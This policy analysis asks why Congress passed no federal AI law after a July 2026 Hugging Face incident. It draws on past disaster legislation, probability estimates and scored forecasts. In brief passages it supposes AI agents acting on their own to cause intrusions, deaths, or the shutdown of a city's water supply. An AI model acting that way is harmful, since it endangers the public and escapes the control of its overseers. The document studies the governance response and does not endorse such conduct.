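|---|---|---|
| Terrorist attacks, September 2001 | USA PATRIOT Act | About six weeks |
| News about thalidomide, July 1962 | Drug amendments of 1962 | Less than three months |
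| Sulfanilamide deaths, autumn 1937 | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | About eight months |
| *Exxon Valdez* spill, March 1989 | Oil Pollution Act | About 17 months |
| Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy, September 2008 | Dodd-Frank Act | About 22 months |
| Bhopal gas leak, December 1984 | Law on emergency planning and disclosure of emissions | About 22 months |
| Hugging Face incident, July 2026 | None by 5 December 2026 | More than four months so far |

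Four of the six laws took longer than the four and a half months that had passed since the July incident. Suppose someone thought in July that the incident had an even chance of eventually leading to a federal law, and that any such law would take about as long as these did. The probability of seeing no law by now would be 4/6 if one was coming and 1 if it was not. The absence of a law so far should therefore lower that person's estimate from 50 per cent to 40 per cent (0.5 × 4/6, divided by 0.5 × 4/6 + 0.5). This is a modest drop, even though many people would call the lack of a law a failure to act.

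The table includes only disasters that led to a law, so it shows how long successful responses took but not how often they happen. The disasters were also far more harmful than the July incident. If the initial chance of a law was only one in ten, the same calculation lowers it to about 7 per cent.

The approaching midterm elections made quick action harder. On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to legislate before the elections was essentially gone. Members of Congress wanted to campaign, and the leaders of both parties knew that control of the chambers might change within weeks.

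But the lame-duck Congress did pass major legislation. On 3 December Trump signed a bipartisan law to speed up permits for pipelines, power plants and factories (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Chairman Guthrie Celebrates the Signing of Bipartisan Permitting Reform*, 2026). Two days earlier, Guthrie, the committee's chairman, had told the House that the committee's work on permitting had included 18 hearings and 81 expert witnesses (*Chairman Guthrie Delivers Floor Remarks on Bipartisan Permitting Reform*, 2026).

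The permitting law is evidence that Congress did not simply run out of days. It had time to pass a contested bill if enough members had already agreed on it. The permitting bill had been long in preparation and the president wanted to sign it, while the frontier bills had neither advantage. Obernolte and Trahan had a draft before the incident, but it was less than two months old, and by November Trahan herself was calling for a different approach to state laws.

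### The dispute over state laws

Another explanation is that Congress could not agree on what to do about state laws. The FRONTIER Act and the Senate negotiators' draft both combined federal safety rules with limits on those laws. Legislators who wanted federal audits would therefore have had to accept weaker state powers, and those who mainly wanted to stop the states would have had to accept the audits.

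Such a compromise can win votes from both sides, but either side can refuse it if waiting looks better. Before the election, Democrats could hope for a stronger position in January, while Republicans who opposed regulation could keep the existing voluntary system by doing nothing. Cruz and Klobuchar did not publicly explain in detail why they could not agree, so this account is an inference from the drafts and the political incentives.

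Oil-spill legislation was stuck on the same question until the *Exxon Valdez* spill. If AI follows that pattern, the July incident was too small to break the deadlock, but a worse one might. Trahan's proposal to let states keep stronger protections is close to what Congress chose in 1990.

Several explanations are probably correct. With no visible victim, doing nothing carried little risk, and the approaching election gave both sides a reason to wait. Trump's opposition made agreement less valuable, because he could veto the result. The accord seems to have contributed least, since the talks had already stopped.

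An earlier surge of interest in AI also ended without an incident or an accord. As Senate majority leader in 2023, when ChatGPT was new, Schumer held private meetings on AI that Hickok and Rotenberg criticise for excluding the public. In 2024 his bipartisan group recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI and safeguards, but Congress did little to follow up. Democratic control of the Senate therefore does not guarantee an AI law, even when the majority leader is interested in the subject.

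### Forecasts of a federal law

In September, the journalist Basu (2026) called consensus on federal AI regulation "almost unimaginable this year" in *Washington's AI paralysis*. Garekar, another journalist, thought significant legislation was unlikely before major incidents occurred.

| Date in 2026 | Forecast | Result by 5 December |
|---|---|---|
| 10 September | Senators may introduce a bipartisan safety bill as early as next week (Gold) | The talks had stalled by 29 September |
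| 14 September | Consensus on federal rules is almost unimaginable this year (Basu) | Correct so far |
| 15 September | Significant legislation is unlikely before major incidents (Garekar) | Correct so far, but with no later disaster to test it |
| 16 September | The window before the midterms is essentially shut (Everett and Gold) | Correct |

The pessimistic forecasts did better, but this is weak evidence of skill. Congress passes few of the bills its members introduce, so someone who always predicted that nothing would happen would usually be right. These forecasts also cover only a few weeks or months, except for Garekar's, which has no end date. Words like "unlikely" are hard to score because they could mean a 5 per cent chance or a 40 per cent one.

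On 20 November, Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported that senators were debating how to establish guardrails quickly in the next Congress, which begins in 2027. The Democrats' promise to act quickly makes legislation that year look more likely than the September forecasts alone would suggest. It doesn't mean a law will pass, though, especially since it comes from people competing for a leadership job.

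### What would make the next incident a better test

One incident that led to no law rules out very little. Suppose every incident like the one in July had the same chance, p, of leading to a federal law within five months. The chance of no law after one incident is 1 − p, which is below 5 per cent only if p is above 95 per cent. The July incident is therefore strong evidence only against the claim that such an event almost always brings a quick law. Three independent incidents without a law would be strong evidence against any p above about 63 per cent, since (1 − 0.63)³ is about 5 per cent. Anthropic's cases don't count as further independent incidents, because they became public as part of the same story.

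The incident also cannot show what would have happened after a disaster. It was an intrusion with no reported deaths, so the fact that it led only to hearings and bills does not refute the theory that change follows many deaths.

Deaths would make the next incident a much stronger test, particularly if investigators could trace them to a model's own actions. Agreement on the cause was one of the conditions Wilkinson and colleagues identified in their work on global crises, so a clear cause would make a failure to legislate harder to explain away.

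A victim that most people depend on, such as a hospital, bank or water company, would also help, because the public would understand at once why an intrusion mattered. At the September hearing, a cybersecurity executive described an attacker who had used AI against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. That attempt failed and, unlike the July event, involved a human attacker. But if an agent shut down an American city's water supply on its own, every member of Congress would have constituents who could imagine losing their own water.

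A company's refusal to cooperate would test self-governance most directly. After the July incident, OpenAI published a report and let outside auditors investigate, although Hawley thought the auditors saw too little. Supporters of voluntary commitments could argue that the system had responded. They could no longer argue this if a company withheld its records and kept running the model, and officials would have to find legal authority to intervene. If the federal government still relied on voluntary promises after such a refusal, that would be much stronger evidence that the voluntary approach persists than its reliance on them in 2026.

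The timing of the next incident will matter too. If Congress passes a law in the spring of 2027 after a serious incident that February, the incident may have contributed little, because Democrats were already planning to legislate. The law's text could help settle this. Provisions already in the November plans would point to the election as the cause, while new ones addressing the particular failure would point to the incident, much as the 1938 drug law's safety requirement reflected the sulfanilamide deaths.

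A useful test would set its deadline before the incident happens. All six laws in the table passed within two years, so two years is a reasonable limit. If an AI system caused deaths, the cause was clear and Congress had a draft ready, but no binding federal law followed within that time, that would be strong evidence against the idea that disasters end self-governance.
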